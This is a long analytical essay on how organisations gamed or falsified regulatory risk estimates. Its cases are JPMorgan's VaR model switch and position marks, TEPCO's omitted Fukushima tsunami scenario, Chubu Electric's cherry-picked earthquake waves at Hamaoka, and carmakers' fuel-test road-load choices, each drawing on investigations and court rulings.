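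He may have been right about the formula, but choosing a split because it gives the lowest charge is plainly gaming, and people rarely write that reason down. Several colleagues told him not to put such proposals in writing, some of them in phone calls that the bank recorded.

Quantitative Research then worked with Hagan on the idea. At the end of March the office divided the existing positions among books to minimise risk-weighted assets. After that a position had to stay in its book, but the office could put each new trade in whichever book kept risk-weighted assets lowest.

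### Model choice, spreadsheet error and disputed prices

The bank and the subcommittee explain the fall in VaR differently. JPMorgan said it developed the new model to comply with Basel 2.5, a 2009 revision of the international capital rules, and that the people involved considered the old model too conservative and the new one a substantial improvement. It mainly blamed poor execution. IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings* quotes Michael Cavanagh, who led the bank's internal review, as citing "sloppy implementation" and calculation mistakes that made VaR too low. The subcommittee concluded that the bank introduced the model to lower VaR, approved it to end the breach of the limit, and then used the extra room for more high-risk trades.

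Both accounts can be true, because the bank's explains why the new number was wrong and the subcommittee's explains why the office was in such a hurry to get a lower one.

The model contained real errors. Staff entered trading data into spreadsheets by hand, and some of the formulas needed repeated correction. According to Forensic Legibility's *case 088*, an anonymous online account, the bank's task force found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. If a price goes from 100 to 102, dividing the change by the average of 101 gives 1.98 percent, while dividing it by the sum of 202 gives 0.99 percent. The mistake therefore halves the measured volatility wherever the formula applies.

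That makes it hard to say how much of the 50 percent drop came from the model's design. A correctly implemented version might have lowered VaR by much less. The mistake also produced the kind of result the office wanted. People expecting a 44 percent drop had little reason to look for an error when they got 50 percent, and I suspect they would have checked the spreadsheets more carefully if VaR had doubled.

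A separate dispute concerned the value, or mark, that traders have to record for every position at the end of each day. If buyers are bidding 98 and sellers are asking 102, the natural mark is about 100. A trader who records 102 for something the bank owns can point to a real quote, but the mark probably overstates the position's value. In internal emails in April, JPMorgan staff wrote that the office had marked its book "at the most advantageous levels" and at the edge of the range between bids and offers. In a call in March, one trader told another, "I can't keep this going". Emails about the 10 April results contain two figures for that day's loss, $5.7 million and $394.7 million.

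JPMorgan later decided that the London traders had overvalued their positions, and in July 2012 it added 660 million dollars to the portfolio's first-quarter losses. That is less than half a percent of the portfolio's notional size, so small differences in valuations were enough to hide large losses. If traders recorded values they did not believe, they falsified the results, even when each value lay within the quoted range. US prosecutors charged two of the London staff over the valuations in 2013 but dropped the case in 2017.

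### What the reviewers and the regulator missed

The Model Review Group was supposed to check the bank's models before anyone used them. After the losses, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, examined the group's work and found that it sometimes approved models after identifying significant deficiencies. The OCC also found that the bank was using 40 VaR models that the group had rejected. The Chief Investment Office had used another VaR model for several years without the required internal approval. The model lacked approval because its developers never sent the documents the reviewers had asked for, and the reviewers did not report this to senior management.

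The OCC also found that the group did not fully know how the bank implemented or used its VaR models. This matters for the January approval. Reviewers who don't know that the people proposing a model are over their risk limit can still judge whether its method is defensible, but they have no reason to ask why those people want a new model now, or whether they would still want it if it gave a higher VaR. Forensic Legibility similarly criticizes the process for judging the method but giving too little weight to who was proposing it.

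The bank largely accepted that its controls had failed. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems poor. The bank's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing to investors, described the losses as a "serious mistake" and announced changes to how the bank approved models. The board wanted managers to know what it expected of the "capabilities, stature, and independence" of risk staff, which is close to the OCC's complaint that the reviewers lacked standing. The filing also warned that regulators might see the facts differently.

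The OCC made its findings in August and November 2012, too late to prevent the losses. The bank had published its VaR results as they fell, rose and fell again during the year, and Levin wrote that regulators raised no objection at the time. The bank also broke the rules by applying some VaR calculations to the portfolio without the required regulatory approval, and by using models that its own reviewers had rejected. The OCC eventually made the bank recalculate and increase its risk-weighted assets.

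In its letter, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs urged regulators to limit banks' discretion over models and to promote standard ones. These changes would make it harder for a trading office to replace a model that had just put it over its limit. They would do less to prevent Hagan's other idea, because he could leave both capital models unchanged and alter only which positions went into each.

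## The tsunami scenario left out at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant lost its power and cooling, and three of its six reactors melted down. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had assumed a maximum tsunami height of 6.1 metres. It also had a 2008 calculation that put the water at 15.7 metres on one part of the site. JPMorgan's traders got their lower number from a new model, but both of TEPCO's figures came from the same method. The 6.1-metre figure was lower because it left out one possible earthquake.

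### Choosing the earthquakes

The design basis of a nuclear plant is the set of extreme events that its defences must withstand. For tsunamis, Japanese operators chose the earthquakes that might send waves to the site, simulated the waves and took the highest. A small mistake can matter a great deal, because water that rises slightly above ground level gets into the buildings. At Fukushima Daiichi the seawater pumps stood 4 metres above the reference sea level, Units 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres, and Units 5 and 6 at 13. (All the heights below use the same reference level.)

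TEPCO took its first design tsunami height for the plant from a tide gauge 50 kilometres to the south, which recorded 3.1 metres after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. According to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that height was still the official design basis in the plant's licence in March 2011.

The later figures came from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002). An operator following it goes through five steps:

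1. Find the historical tsunamis that hit the area hardest, and model each earthquake's fault so that the simulation reproduces the recorded heights.
2. Divide the sea floor into source regions, and give each one a standard earthquake at least as strong as the largest in its historical record.
3. Vary the details of each standard earthquake, such as the fault's position, depth and angle, and simulate the waves from every version.
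4. Take the highest result at the plant and add the usual high tide.
5. Check that the answer exceeds every historical tsunami at the site.

The third step provides the safety margin, which on average made the design tsunami twice as high as the historical ones. TEPCO ran 145 simulations for Fukushima Daiichi in 2002, and the highest wave was 5.7 metres. It came from a region fairly close to shore where an earthquake of about magnitude 7.9 had occurred in 1938. TEPCO responded by raising equipment at the seawater pumps. In 2009 it repeated the exercise with newer seabed and tide data and got 6.1 metres.

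None of the 145 simulations included an earthquake in the Japan Trench directly off Fukushima, where one plate of the earth's crust slides under another. The method included earthquake sources near the trench further north, where an earthquake in 1896 had caused an enormous tsunami, and further south, where another had struck in 1677. It left out the stretch between them because that stretch had no record of such an earthquake. The society assumed that on coasts with repeated earthquakes, the largest one in each region "would have already occurred", and varying the angle of a fault across 145 simulations did not test that assumption.

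The rest of the method worked rather well. It was also used at Onagawa, a plant 120 kilometres to the north where the records included very large tsunamis. There it gave a height of 13.6 metres, and the 2011 wave reached 13.8 metres. The close match was partly luck, since nobody had simulated a magnitude 9 earthquake, but it suggests that the main problem at Fukushima was the list of earthquakes rather than the simulation of the waves.

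### The authors and the regulator

A subcommittee of the civil engineers' society wrote the method. Its members included well-known tsunami scientists. The published list does not give the members' employers, but two of the names, Sakai Toshiaki and Takao Makoto, match those of TEPCO engineers who later worked on the company's tsunami estimates. These two engineers went on to press TEPCO to prepare for a much higher wave, so their apparent membership is not good evidence that the industry wrote itself a lenient standard.

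The national safety guideline called for designers to consider tsunamis but did not specify how. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), agreed with TEPCO that the society's method was adequate. But NISA never asked TEPCO to apply it, and TEPCO never formally submitted the results, so NISA neither approved nor rejected them. According to the IAEA, TEPCO's estimate almost doubled in 2002, but the change did not attract NISA's attention for nine years. German banks, by contrast, needed a supervisor's approval before using their models.

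In August 2002, NISA disclosed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records, and it responded by making periodic safety reviews compulsory. The tsunami estimate, which contained no false data, still received no formal review. An investigation commission set up by Japan's parliament later described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

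### The 2002 forecast

In July 2002, five months after the society published its method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion issued a long-term forecast that a "tsunami earthquake" of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the trench from Sanriku in the north to Boso in the south, including off Fukushima. In a tsunami earthquake, the fault slips slowly but a long way, so the waves can be much larger than people would expect from the shaking.

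The civil engineers wrote their method before the forecast existed, and they wrote it for the whole country, so it is poor evidence that anyone was trying to spare Fukushima. From July 2002, however, TEPCO had to decide whether to add the earthquake it left out.

Seismologists disagreed about the forecast. After the disaster, the government's investigators interviewed several of them for the Cabinet Secretariat's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the investigation's final report. Some supported the forecast, including Kunihiko Shimazaki, who argued that the historical record was too short to rule out such an earthquake off Fukushima. Others kept to the older view that tsunami earthquakes happen only in particular places. Hardly anyone expected a magnitude 9 earthquake in the Japan Trench, because a widely accepted theory held that earthquakes of that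 size required a younger plate, as in Chile or Alaska.

Shimazaki was right about the record, which covered only about four centuries. After the disaster the Headquarters estimated that earthquakes like the one in 2011 recur about every 600 years. If they occur at random, a 400-year record will contain none about half the time.

Another government body, the Central Disaster Management Council, considered the forecast between 2003 and 2006 and left the Fukushima earthquake out of its national planning. Many members of its expert panel had wanted to include areas with no recorded earthquakes. The council's staff explained that including an earthquake would oblige the authorities to plan for it, which required persuasive evidence, and that the forecast gave no model of the fault. This is a reasonable argument for a council deciding what to require of towns along hundreds of kilometres of coast,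 but it is weaker for a nuclear plant, which has to plan for much rarer events.

### The result of 15.7 metres

In 2006 Japan revised its guidelines on earthquake safety, and NISA asked operators to check their existing plants against them. Operators had to consider tsunamis that were very unlikely but could reasonably be expected during a plant's life. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, uses court testimony and prosecutors' records to reconstruct what followed. By about December 2007 TEPCO's civil engineers had decided to adopt the government forecast. The forecast had no fault model, so they used the model of the 1896 earthquake, whose tsunami had reached a height of 38 metres further north, and placed it at the trench off Fukushima.

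A TEPCO subsidiary ran the calculation in spring 2008. The calculated waves were 8.4 to 10.2 metres high in front of the reactors, but the water reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, nearly 6 metres above the ground on which Units 1 to 4 stood. The engineers began to study a seawall and an offshore breakwater.

Their managers were not convinced. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the deputy head of the department, later told prosecutors that he had thought it unrealistic to build defences against a tsunami that high. His superior, Masao Yoshida, said that academics could call an earthquake possible "as much as they like" without making it a proper basis for design. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the forecast. TEPCO would keep its existing estimate until the study was finished.

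Takao, who managed the tsunami work, testified that he "lost heart" at the meeting. His colleague Toshimichi Kaneto expected the society to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, because TEPCO had no technical material that could overturn the forecast. Sakai, the head of their group, saw the decision as "buying time". Yamashita admitted to prosecutors that there had been no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

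The delay made it harder to prepare. In 2009 the civil engineers proposed a team from several departments to plan defences. Another manager asked Sakai how he could expect busy manufacturers to work on a problem when TEPCO had not settled the height of the water. Sakai had to agree, and he could not settle the height himself because Muto had given the question to the society.

### The tsunami of 869

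TEPCO also had evidence from the Jogan earthquake of 869, which sent a tsunami far inland on the coast north of the plant. By 2008 geologists had used the sediment the tsunami left to model an earthquake of about magnitude 8.4. TEPCO applied the society's method to this earthquake and calculated water levels of 8.7 to 9.2 metres at the reactors. The main buildings would have stayed dry, but the water would have been far above the level TEPCO had allowed for when it raised the pump equipment.

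The model was uncertain, and the geologists themselves wanted more sediment data. TEPCO dug five boreholes near its two Fukushima plants. The two to the north contained tsunami deposits and the three to the south did not. TEPCO thought this did not quite fit the model, so it called for further surveys.

On 3 March 2011, TEPCO met officials who were revising the government forecast. The draft warned that huge tsunamis had struck parts of the coast several times, and TEPCO asked them to change wording that made Jogan-type earthquakes sound frequent. Okuyama writes that a new draft a few days later added that there was too little data to tell whether such earthquakes had recurred. TEPCO may have wanted greater accuracy, but it was also trying to soften a document that could have obliged it to raise its estimate. The officials rewrote the text after the disaster, and according to the Cabinet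 Secretariat, the published version did not reflect TEPCO's request. TEPCO showed NISA its higher estimates on 7 March, four days before the tsunami.

### The estimates and the wave of 2011

| Estimate | Earthquake assumed | At the reactors' seafront (m) | Highest on the site (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original licence, 1966 | Chile, 1960 | 3.1 | – |
| Society's method, 2002 | Off Fukushima, 1938 | 5.7 | – |
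| Same method, new data, 2009 | Off Fukushima, 1938 | 6.1 | – |
| Jogan trial | Jogan, 869 | 8.7–9.2 | Main ground dry |
| Forecast trial, 2008 | 1896 earthquake, moved to Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 | 15.7 |
| Actual wave, March 2011 | Magnitude 9.0 | 13.1 | 15.5 |

The trial calculation's maximum of 15.7 metres was close to the actual flood's 15.5 metres partly by coincidence. The calculation put the highest water at the southern end of the site and was about 3 to 5 metres too low in front of the reactors. TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* found that the flood had reached 14 to 15 metres across most of the seaward side of the main buildings. The real earthquake was also far larger than the simulated one. It seems to have combined a rupture near the trench, like that of 1896, with one nearer the coast, like Jogan, and some of the waves reached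 the plant together and reinforced each other.

A wall built exactly to the trial's results might therefore have been too low where height was needed. Other precautions did not depend on predicting the wave accurately. TEPCO's shareholders later argued that the company could have put an emergency power source on higher ground, which would have helped against almost any flood of this kind.

### Inconvenient scenario or reasonable doubt

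TEPCO gave the IAEA several reasons for not acting on the trials, all of them true. History recorded no magnitude 8 earthquake in the trench off Fukushima. The society's method was the accepted standard, and other operators used it too. The disaster council and two prefectures had also left the earthquake out, Japanese scientists did not consider magnitude 9 credible, and the Jogan tsunami needed more research. It is also normal to ask a body of experts about a contested forecast, and this one looks more convincing after 2011 than it did in 2008. Even Shimazaki withdrew part of his theory after the disaster, because the earthquake had not happened the way he expected.

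These are reasons to doubt the forecast, but TEPCO gave it no weight in its estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that experts give the forecast a 20 percent chance of being right, and that if it is, a tsunami above 10 metres will come once in 1,000 years. The yearly chance is then 1 in 5,000. That is twice the 1 in 10,000 that the IAEA describes as the usual standard for extreme natural events, so defences would be needed even if the forecast was probably wrong.

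TEPCO had made a real calculation of this sort in 2006, using a trial version of a method the society was developing. It estimated the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 metres as between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. If that was right, the risk was low enough for the company to wait. However, TEPCO did not treat the figure as the actual frequency of such tsunamis, which makes it hard to defend the decision two years later on that basis.

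The IAEA also thinks the standard method was out of line with international practice long before 2008. Where historical records were short, engineers elsewhere assumed a magnitude above the largest on record, placed the earthquake at the point nearest the plant, or looked at similar faults in other countries. The earthquakes in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, both above magnitude 9, were on the same belt around the Pacific as Japan. By this argument, the exclusion was a mistake from the start, though an entire industry made it.

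The case that TEPCO gamed its risk model rests on what it did in 2008. Its engineers accepted the earthquake scenario before they knew what wave it would produce, and its managers set the scenario aside afterwards. Yamashita objected to the result because of what accepting it would entail. Yoshida objected to the quality of the forecast, which would have been an equal concern if the wave had been 5 metres high. It is unclear from the testimony which objection mattered more to Muto. Ōyama (2014), who compared several of the official investigations, attributes the failure to act mainly to a "management reason".

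Muto also decided to run the plant on the lower figure while experts studied the forecast. That choice was separate from the decision to have the forecast studied, and it needed its own justification. The IAEA holds that an operator with a new, higher estimate should take interim precautions until it knows more. TEPCO could have protected its backup power in 2008 without conceding that the forecast was correct. It also could not expect experience to correct the estimate in time, because the event that a plant's model leaves out may never occur during the plant's life.

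### The court cases

The parliamentary commission, NAIIC, called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster". The courts were more divided, partly because they had to decide whether particular people were at fault.

Court-appointed lawyers charged three former executives, Muto, Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, with negligence causing death and injury. The case covered 44 deaths, mostly of sick and elderly people whom the authorities had evacuated. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, ruling that they could not have foreseen such an earthquake and tsunami (World Nuclear News, *Court clears three former Tepco executives*). The High Court upheld the acquittals. In March 2025 the Supreme Court did the same for Muto and Takekuro, again finding that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable. Katsumata had died by then. The case ended without anyone bearing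 criminal responsibility (The Japan Times, 2025).

TEPCO's shareholders had more success at first, when the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives in July 2022 to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the judges found that the government forecast had "considerable scientific reliability" because leading researchers had compiled it, and they found the 15.7-metre estimate similarly reliable. They treated Muto's referral to the civil engineers as a failure to act and called the delay extremely irrational.

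The Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling on 6 June 2025. It held that the executives "cannot be found to have had this foreseeability" before the earthquake (Taipei Times, 2025). The forecast was not "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

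The two civil courts considered the same forecast and the same calculation, but they differed over how reliable a warning has to be before directors must act on it. Under the High Court's standard, an alarming study is not enough by itself to make directors liable for failing to act. That does not make 6.1 metres a sound estimate, because a forecast can be too uncertain to make an executive personally liable and still be credible enough to include in a safety calculation. According to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, the High Court added that current directors might be liable if a similar accident happened again. This reasoning gives a company a clear legal motive to plan for a repeat of the last disaster, but much less of a motive to plan for an earthquake that its experts still disagree about.

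## The choice of earthquake waves at Hamaoka

TEPCO kept its tsunami estimate low by leaving out an earthquake. At Hamaoka, a nuclear plant on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, the regulator made the owner, Chubu Electric, add one. Chubu then picked a convenient simulation of that earthquake and gave the regulator a false account of how it had made the choice.

Chubu Electric stopped the plant's reactors in 2011 at the government's request, because seismologists expect a very large earthquake in the nearby Nankai Trough. It applied to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in 2014 to restart Unit 4 and in 2015 to restart Unit 3. The NRA replaced NISA after the Fukushima accident and applies stricter standards.

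### Twenty simulations and one representative wave

A plant's operator must calculate a design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking that the plant must withstand. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, describes two common methods. The first uses a formula, fitted to past records, to turn the size and distance of an earthquake into a response spectrum, which shows how strong the shaking is for slow and fast vibrations. The second simulates the rupture of the fault and calculates the wave that reaches the plant.

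Chubu Electric used both, and the false account concerned the simulations. Its program simulated a large earthquake by combining many small ones. It used random numbers for details that nobody can know in advance, such as the point in each patch of the fault where the waves start. Two runs with different random numbers therefore give different shaking for the same earthquake, and neither is more correct than the other.

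In January 2019 the company told the NRA that it dealt with this randomness in three steps:

1. Simulate the earthquake 20 times with different random numbers.
2. Convert each wave into a response spectrum and average the 20 spectra.
3. Take the wave whose spectrum differs least from the average, adding up the differences in the north-south, east-west and vertical directions.

The company called the result the representative wave. This procedure is not especially cautious, since roughly half of the simulated waves would shake the plant harder than the average. Kamisawa, who writes for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a group critical of nuclear power, objects to it even when a company follows it honestly. But it leaves the company no choice of wave, because the random numbers determine which one it must use.

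### Method 1 and Method 2

Chubu Electric often used other methods. It described two in *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026), a report it submitted to the NRA and the industry ministry on 31 March 2026.

Under Method 1, which the company was using by about 2012, staff produced many sets of 20 waves instead of a single set. They might combine ten choices of one kind of random number with ten of another to make 100 sets, each with its own representative wave. Then they picked one of the 100. The contractor that ran the simulations left the rejected waves out of its reports, so the company could not reconstruct how staff had made each choice.

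Method 2 began in 2018, after the NRA had asked for tougher assumptions. That May it told the company to include an earthquake on the A-17 fault, which runs close to the plant, and to assume that earthquakes around the site could start at a shallower depth than 8 kilometres. The company settled on 5 kilometres and had to run its simulations again. Staff looked through the representative waves from the new sets, as in Method 1, and found none that suited them. They then did the following:

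1. Put every single wave into a spreadsheet, for example all 2,000 waves from 100 sets.
2. Keep only the waves that stayed within the design spectrum, which the company had already drawn up from the formula.
3. Plot those waves and pick one.
4. Choose 19 others from the whole pool so that the picked wave was the closest to the average of the 20.

For earthquakes on the plate boundary that also set off a nearby fault, staff expected such strong shaking that they went straight to Method 2, where they might accept a wave up to 1.1 times the design spectrum. They also checked their choice with the engineers responsible for the plant's equipment and buildings before making it official. This reversed the normal order of work, in which those engineers were supposed to design for whatever shaking the earthquake team calculated.

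The NRA made two inputs more severe, and the company offset part of this change at a later step that the NRA was not checking. Colliard's model of banks predicts something similar: banks' estimates become more optimistic after a regulator tightens the rules.

### How far each method can lower the result

Suppose the strength of a single wave varies around the true mean with a standard deviation of 15 percent. The average of 20 waves then has a standard deviation of 15 ÷ √20, or about 3.4 percent. If a company runs 20 sets of 20 waves and keeps the set with the lowest average, that average will typically be 1.87 of these smaller standard deviations, or about 6 percent, below the true mean. With 100 sets, it will typically be only about 8 percent below the true mean.

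| Procedure (invented example) | Typical result compared with the true mean |
|---|---|
| One set of 20 waves | Usually within 3.4%, above or below |
| Lowest of 20 sets | 6% below |
| Lowest of 100 sets | 8% below |
| One set made from the 20 weakest of 2,000 waves | 40% below |

Method 1 soon stops helping because every set contains strong waves as well as weak ones. Method 2 avoids this limit by letting a company pick almost any wave it has simulated, as long as it can find suitable waves to put around it.

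The example represents each wave by a single number, which makes Method 1 look weaker than it was. A real wave is stronger at some rates of vibration than at others, so a wave close to the average overall can still be weak at the rate that matters most for a particular pipe. The example still fits what happened with the A-17 fault, where staff turned to Method 2 because repeating the honest procedure many times had not produced a wave they wanted.

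### The 225 waves

Chubu Electric selected 225 representative waves for the review. For its March report, the company tried to work out from the contractor's documents how it had chosen each wave.

| How the company chose the wave | Waves |
|---|---|
| Method 1 | 105 |
| Method 2 | 3 |
| Same random numbers as a related simulation | 40 |
| Unclear from the documents | 77 |
| Total | 225 |

The first two figures are minimums, and the second is probably far too low. Staff told the company's investigators that they had used Method 2 for 80 waves in 2018 and 2019. The 3 confirmed waves and the 77 unclear ones also add up to 80. This may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if Method 2 had left fewer traces in the contractor's documents.

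The 40 waves in the third row show how a reasonable choice can carry over an unreasonable one. Some simulations were more severe versions of a basic one, for example with a larger release of stress on the fault. With new random numbers, the severe version could have come out weaker than the basic one by chance, so it made sense for the company to reuse the same numbers. But 37 of the 40 waves trace back to simulations for which the company had used Method 1 or Method 2, according to the breakdown in Chubu Electric's *報告の概要* (2026), a set of summary slides.

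An outside committee of lawyers later established more than the company had, finding improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The committee could not judge the other 17 (a figure from Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026)) because there were too few records.

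### Valid simulations and a false statement

All 2,000 waves in the pool could be valid simulations. They came from the same kind of calculation, and a reviewer who reran one with the same random numbers should get the same wave. But the statement about how the company had selected its wave was false. The NRA understood "closest to the average of 20" to mean that the wave was typical of that earthquake, when under Method 2 it meant only that staff had found 19 other waves that made it look typical.

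Method 1 is a less clear case of falsification, but the company's description was still misleading enough to count. Someone could defend it as literally true of one set, since the submitted wave was the closest to the average of 20 waves with different random numbers. But the company left out all the other sets, so a reader would assume that it had run only 20 simulations and accepted the result.

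It is also hard to see what honest reason the company could have given. Unlike a bank's data window, a random number doesn't describe anything real, so the only reasons to prefer one to another are consistency between related simulations and the wave it produces.

Chubu Electric could have truthfully told the NRA that it had run 100 sets and picked the one it preferred, and the NRA could have rejected that approach. Some of the company's staff wanted roughly that disclosure. In August 2018 someone in the nuclear civil engineering department pointed out that the review documents did not explain how the company selected its waves. Colleagues later said repeatedly that the documents should describe what the department actually did. Five months after the first complaint, the company described to the NRA a selection method that it was not using.

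By that meeting, the company had already settled 70 of the 225 waves. Until then, repeated sampling under Method 1 might have passed for gaming, because it contradicted no rule in the documents. Once the company stated a rule, the same practice was falsification. Koshun Yamaoka, the NRA commissioner in charge of earthquake and tsunami reviews, compared it to "fabrication or falsification" in research, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

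### The 1,200 gal motion

In September 2023, after about nine years of review, the NRA accepted a design basis ground motion of 1,200 gal for the part of the site that includes Units 3 and 4. A gal is one centimetre per second squared, so 1,200 gal is a little more than the acceleration of gravity.

According to Chubu Electric's *浜岡原子力発電所の基準地震動について* (2024), that figure came from the response-spectrum method, not from one of the selected waves, and the fault simulations reached 1,173 gal. The simulations still mattered because they could have shown that 1,200 gal was too low. Near Unit 5, where the ground amplifies shaking, they reached 2,094 gal and exceeded the 2,000 gal from the response spectrum. At Units 3 and 4 the two methods seemed to support each other, but staff had used the design spectrum as a ceiling when they picked at least some of the waves.

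Kamisawa guesses that the company wanted to avoid greatly exceeding 1,200 gal horizontally and 600 vertically. For the A-17 fault this is more than a guess, because staff using Method 2 explicitly searched for waves that stayed within the design spectrum. Tetsuya Toyoda, the head of the company's nuclear power department, said there had probably been an intention "to make the seismic motion appear smaller". A lower design motion can reduce the cost of strengthening a plant and shorten the work.

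None of this shows how far the company underestimated the shaking. As of March 2026, the company had not established what results the proper procedure would have given. The German researchers could compare banks' estimates with later defaults, but checking the 1,200 gal figure that way would mean waiting for a Nankai Trough earthquake. The remaining option is to rerun the simulations with a selection rule that nobody can adjust afterwards.

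### From the tip to the disclosure

The NRA learned of the practice through a tip from outside the agency in February 2025, not through its own review. In May it asked Chubu Electric about its calculations. After the first meeting, company staff told their president that they could explain everything on technical grounds. They continued to do so until the fourth meeting, on 30 October, when the NRA asked to see the contractor's original reports and documents showing the company's instructions.

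Within weeks of that request, in late November, the nuclear civil engineering department told the company's compliance division that the reports revealed Method 1 and that it had no reasonable explanation. A few days later it reported Method 2 as well. The company informed the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026. Two days later, the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said he expected the screening to "go back to square one" (Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric N-Plant Screening to Be Scrapped* (2026)).

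The contractor's reports mattered so much partly because the company had written down very little itself. It gave the contractor detailed instructions in meetings and emails, and a few people in the department reviewed the choice of waves without recording their reasons. The company's internal nuclear audits mainly checked whether staff followed the rules, which was of little use here because the department had never written the required plan for producing the design motion.

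The NRA then inspected the company and reported on 1 July 2026 that staff had kept altering the evidence during the inquiry. According to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026), they collected and rewrote data after the NRA's questioning began in May 2025, affecting 69 of the 225 sets. The inspectors also found that the company had asked the contractor to select favourable waves from more than 1,000 candidates, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. Yamanaka said he suspected a cover-up and felt there had been "malicious intent".

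### The committee's findings and the withdrawal

The outside committee's report, published on 14 September 2026, traced the falsification back to about 2012 and linked it to pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Senior management dismissed concerns that whistleblowers raised in 2019 and 2021. The committee found that top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team working on the application (ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026)). It did not directly link the president, Kingo Hayashi, or the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, to the manipulation.

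The committee also found a strong belief within the company that its method of estimating the shaking was correct (オオツ, 2026, *中部電力、浜岡不正「経営責任」で会長・社長退任*), which helps explain why the internal warnings changed nothing. Some of the staff may therefore have sincerely thought that 1,200 gal was high enough and that a simulation above it was a freak result, but an engineer who believes a result is right can still give a false account of how he got it.

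Yamanaka had raised the possibility of formally rejecting the reactors, but the NRA wanted to see the committee's report before deciding. Chubu Electric said on the day the report came out that it would withdraw both applications. The NRA had not yet announced a decision. Hayashi and Katsuno resigned at the end of the month.

The industry ministry then ordered the company to improve how it runs its business. On 26 November the company submitted a plan with 36 measures and an outside committee to check on them (日本時事新聞's *中部電力、業務改善計画を経産相に提出* (2026)). It also asked Katsuno to return half of six months' pay and the former head of the nuclear civil engineering department to return half of two years' salary, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). Hayashi has said the company will eventually apply again to restart both reactors.

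## Car fuel-consumption tests in Europe and the United States

Anyone can compare a car's official fuel consumption with the fuel it burns, whereas nobody can check Chubu Electric's estimate of the shaking at Hamaoka until a great earthquake comes. In *From Laboratory to Road International*, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2017) estimated that new cars in Europe burned on average about 9 percent more fuel than their official figures in 2001 and 42 percent more in 2015. With a gap of 42 percent, a car officially rated at 100 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilometre emits 142 grams on the road.

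The official rating comes from a laboratory test, which a new model must pass before its maker can sell it. The maker prepares the test car and supplies some of the inputs. Regulators use the results to decide whether the maker's whole fleet meets its CO2 target.

The rules allowed most of the choices in this section, but they did not allow Volkswagen's "defeat device", software that recognised a laboratory test and reduced the car's nitrogen oxide emissions only during the test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had manipulated millions of cars.

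### Road load and the coastdown test

In the laboratory, the car stays in place while its wheels turn on rollers. It meets no wind and does not have to move its own weight forward, so the rollers have to resist the wheels as a road would. This resistance is called the road load. If it is set too low, the engine does less work and burns less fuel.

The maker finds the road load outdoors, with a coastdown test:

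1. A driver takes the car up to a high speed on a test track, for example 130 km/h, and puts it in neutral.
2. Instruments record how long the car takes to slow from one reference speed to the next.
3. Engineers use these times and the car's mass to calculate the force slowing it at each speed.
4. They summarise the forces in three numbers, which the laboratory enters into the rollers.

The force slowing a coasting car equals its mass multiplied by its loss of speed and divided by the time taken. If a 1,500-kilogram car takes 10 seconds to slow from 105 to 95 km/h, the force is about 417 newtons. If it takes 10.5 seconds, the force is about 397 newtons, or 5 percent less, so the car appears to need less force to keep moving. Carmakers rarely repeat the test while a model is in production.

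### Small gains under the old European test

Until 2017 Europe used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). Its rules left makers room at several points:

- **Tyres.** A maker could use tyres with part of the tread worn away, which roll more easily than new ones.
- **Track.** The maker chose the track, so it could pick one with a very smooth surface, and the rules tolerated a slight slope.
- **Vehicle preparation.** Mechanics could align the wheels and adjust the brakes for the least possible drag.
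- **Battery charge.** The car could start the laboratory test with a full battery and finish with a partly empty one. The engine then burned less fuel to generate electricity.
- **The declared value.** Makers typically declared a CO2 figure about 4 percent below the one they had measured, according to BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, an article by a British vehicle-leasing association.

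None of these has to be large. Suppose that a car would emit 150 grams per kilometre in a test with ordinary tyres, an ordinary track and no other help. The reductions below are invented:

| Choice | Reduction | Result (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Partly worn tyres | 3% | 145.5 |
| Smooth track | 2% | 142.6 |
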